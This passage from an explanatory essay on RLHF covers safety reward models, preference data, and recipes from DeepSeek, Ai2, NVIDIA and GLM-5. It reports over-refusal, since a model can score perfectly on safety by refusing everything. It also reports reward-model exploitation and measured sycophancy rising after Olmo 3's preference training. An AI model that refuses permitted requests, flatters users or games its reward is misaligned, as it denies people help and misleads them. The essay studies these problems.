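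Automatic checks can also catch clearly harmful answers. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. But a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a lock without its key, and ten of them are burglars. If the developer considers helping a burglar 50 times as bad as turning away an honest person, the model should answer, because helping the ten burglars is as bad as turning away 500 honest people, and refusing would turn away 990. If the developer considers it 100 times as bad, helping the burglars is as bad as turning away 1,000 honest people, so the model should refuse. No check on the answers can determine which number is right. Liu, Shi and Sun describe research on keeping the rate of harmful responses below a guaranteed limit, but someone still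 has to choose the limit.

When users want different things, a program can check whether an answer follows the preferences they state, such as a language or a unit of measurement. Surveys can reveal other preferences. For example, the PRISM dataset records how 1,500 people in 75 countries reacted to answers from 21 language models, along with details of each person's background. Such data can show how preferences differ between people, but it can't determine whose preferences should count.

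Suppose one style of answer scores 9 out of 10 with 80 percent of users and 2 with the rest, while another scores 7 with everyone. The first has the higher average, 7.6 against 7, but the second is better for the least satisfied users. Liu, Shi and Sun list as an open question whether RLHF should aim for the average preference, the preferences of particular groups or a compromise between them.

For unclear requests, a developer could give a simulated user a hidden goal, let the model ask questions, and reward it if its final answer meets the goal. This would measure whether the questions were useful, but not how many questions real people will put up with. It also assumes that the user has a settled goal from the start, whereas the receptionist might discover only on reading a draft that it sounds too grateful.

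Finally, people have to check that the grader measures the right thing. A program can test whether a judge model gives the same verdict twice, or whether its verdict changes when the two answers swap places. But a consistent judge can still prefer the worse answer. To address this, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for research reports, partly by rewarding rubrics that give a higher score to the report people preferred.

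A model that judges which of two answers is better can match people's choices half the time by guessing, so agreement alone doesn't show that it understands those choices. If it has a sound reason 60 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, it will be right 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) therefore also rewards the model when the main points of its explanation match a critique written by a person. Because such critiques are expensive, a second model learns from a limited number of them to predict how well an explanation would match. This worked about as well as using human critiques throughout.

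### Recipes without new human comparisons

DeepSeek's method for R1 shows that a developer can build a helpfulness reward model from AI preferences. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the winning and losing answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. This produced 66,000 pairs.

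*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of the report, gives scores for each stage of training.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
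| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1, after reinforcement learning on both | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the maths score by 15 points but had mixed effects on the two chat tests. The final stage added less than 2 points in maths but 17 to 25 in chat.

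The preference rewards, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 steps (section 1), can't be credited with all the gains in chat, because the final stage also included rule-based rewards and new kinds of prompt. The Arena-Hard result needs particular caution because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using a prompt in that benchmark's format.

Ai2 went further with Olmo 3 by creating preference pairs that nobody had to judge. For the reasoning model, it gave each of 200,000 prompts to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. It then trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's response, assuming the larger model would usually do better.

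The contrast between the two responses mattered more than the quality of the better one. A development version of Olmo averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and coding. Training it to imitate the larger model's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while training it to prefer them over the smaller model's raised it to 72.9. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that became more helpful after training on the same pairs, without losing reasoning ability.

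For Olmo's reinforcement learning, Ai2 used programs to check maths, code and whether responses followed precise instructions. A Qwen3 model scored chat responses from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer. Chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning model. In a separate experiment, training only on precise instructions made Olmo better at following them but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Training on the full mixture avoided this drop, which Ai2 credits to the Qwen3 model's scores.

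Using a judge to score chat responses during reinforcement learning doesn't always protect chat quality, however. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a version without long reasoning, scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after supervised fine-tuning and 69.7 after training on preference pairs, some of which a GPT model had judged. Reinforcement learning then lowered that score to 59.8, while raising the model's score on the maths benchmark AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9. The chat score fell even though more than a quarter of the prompts in Ai2's Instruct mixture were chat.

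Replacing human raters didn't get rid of flattery either, so they are not the only source of the bias that section 3 described. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after training on preference pairs and stayed high through RLVR. Pairs that simply contrasted a strong and a weak model led to more sycophancy than pairs judged by a GPT model.

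DeepSeek and Ai2 show that a developer can build a capable assistant without collecting new human comparisons. Their assistants may still depend indirectly on earlier ones, because the models that supplied the judgements and preferred answers had themselves been post-trained, possibly on human preferences.

### Recipes that still use human comparisons

NVIDIA has continued to use human preferences in its open Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human judgements from the HelpSteer3 dataset, choices made by visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this data. Its reward model is a language model that writes about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses require 28 comparisons.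 NVIDIA also adjusted the reward for length and added a bonus for good, concise responses.

Where preferences fit into training varies even within one company. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after RLVR, meant to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), published two months later, describes a single RLVR stage that covers chat, safety and "general model usability" as well as maths and code. The name of a training stage therefore doesn't reliably show how checkable its tasks are.

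GLM-5 combines three kinds of reward for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can specify. Reward models that output a single score give steady results but are easier to exploit. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The report does not give the number of preference labels used to train these reward models or identify who provided them.

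According to Lambert, many recipes in 2026 train several specialist models and then combine them into one. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, then trained separate teacher models for different abilities, and finally trained a single student to match them. This lets a developer teach maths with a verifier and conversation with a preference score, without balancing the two rewards in one run.

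People also contribute by building tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports separate training runs on five sets of tasks that experts built for the data company Surge AI. The software-engineering set raised the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9 to 92.1 percent. Once experts have designed tasks like these and their grading, the model can practise without anyone reading its attempts.

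The developers of the strongest models disclose much less. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, but warns that developers may leave techniques they used out of their reports. A report that doesn't mention human comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use them.

### Does training need a learned preference score?

The recipes better support the claim that training needs some kind of preference score. DeepSeek, Ai2, NVIDIA and GLM-5's developers all used a model to score or compare open-ended responses. In the controlled experiment in section 7, chat training with a reward model also led to AlpacaEval 2 scores about twice as high as maths training with a verifier did.

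There may be alternatives to this common practice, though. Fine-tuning on examples can do part of the job. After fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations, and before any preference reward, R1 scored twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as R1-Zero. Section 8's keyword-matching program did slightly better than a reward model. A language model's judgment of what makes a good answer had shaped the keywords, but no learned model scored responses during training.

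The answer also depends on what counts as a learned preference score. Ai2's chat judge was an ordinary language model that followed written instructions, and Ai2 didn't train it on comparisons for this purpose. Olmo 3 therefore shows that a developer can manage without a reward model fitted to preference pairs. But if the term includes any model that rates overall quality, every recipe above used a learned preference score.

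### Feedback from written principles

The strongest case against human labels is AI feedback guided by written principles. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Liu, Shi and Sun describe it as having two stages. In the first, a helpful model not yet trained to avoid harm answers a set of prompts, criticises its answers against the principles, and rewrites them. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt and an AI evaluator chooses the better one. Developers use these choices instead of human labels to train the reward model, or use them to train the policy directly.

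A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun cites 2024 research by Lee and colleagues, which found that AI feedback could match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. The survey also notes that many systems still use some human supervision to keep quality from drifting.

In other comparisons, people do better. In the Skywork experiment from section 3, a reward model improved far more when people vetted the preference pairs than when language models did. The type of task may explain why the results differ. A capable model can judge a summary by reading it alongside the original, but Skywork's reviewers did best when they could search the web and test code. AI judges can now use those tools too, so people's advantage may not last.

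Physicians had less of an advantage in the HealthBench experiment in section 8, where a model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as good as theirs.

Collecting more AI labels doesn't correct a bias in the AI judge. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer, but an AI judge chooses the long one 60 percent of the time. A million AI labels would measure the judge's preference very precisely but still give the wrong answer about people's. A random sample of 500 people would put the share who prefer the short answer between about 56 and 64 percent, which is enough to reveal the mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun describe work by Xia and colleagues (2026) on combining many biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data.

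AI feedback still needs people to write the principles and provide the data that show whether the judge applies them well. Defenders of human feedback usually make this point, and it is a good argument for human standards. It does little to justify collecting human comparisons in bulk, because writing a few pages of principles and checking 500 verdicts takes far less time than labelling 66,000 pairs.

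### Who decides what counts as good?

Models can also write the principles. The model that writes rubrics for research reports produces one for each question, and its training rewards include one from an AI judge and one based on human choices. But only the human choices connect its rubrics to what readers want. If another model made those choices, the training could show that the two models agreed, but not that people would agree with either.

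The same problem affects any experiment meant to show that people are no longer needed. To compare a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, researchers need a standard for "good". If they ask people to judge, they are still using human feedback, and if they use a model instead, they are assuming that it can replace human judgement, which is what the experiment was meant to test. In the GPT-4o case, some of the human testers correctly judged what the automated evaluations got wrong.

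A developer could let a model set its own standards, and the mathematics of training wouldn't prevent it. The result would be good by the model's standards, but people would still have decided to accept those standards. The claim that human standards are necessary is therefore the best supported of the three, though partly because it doesn't specify how many people must be involved, which people, or how often.

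In practice, the group judging a model's answers can be small. Ai2's researchers chose between versions of Olmo 3 partly by reading answers to a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. This can catch problems that benchmarks miss, but AI researchers and dental receptionists may disagree about what makes a good resignation letter.
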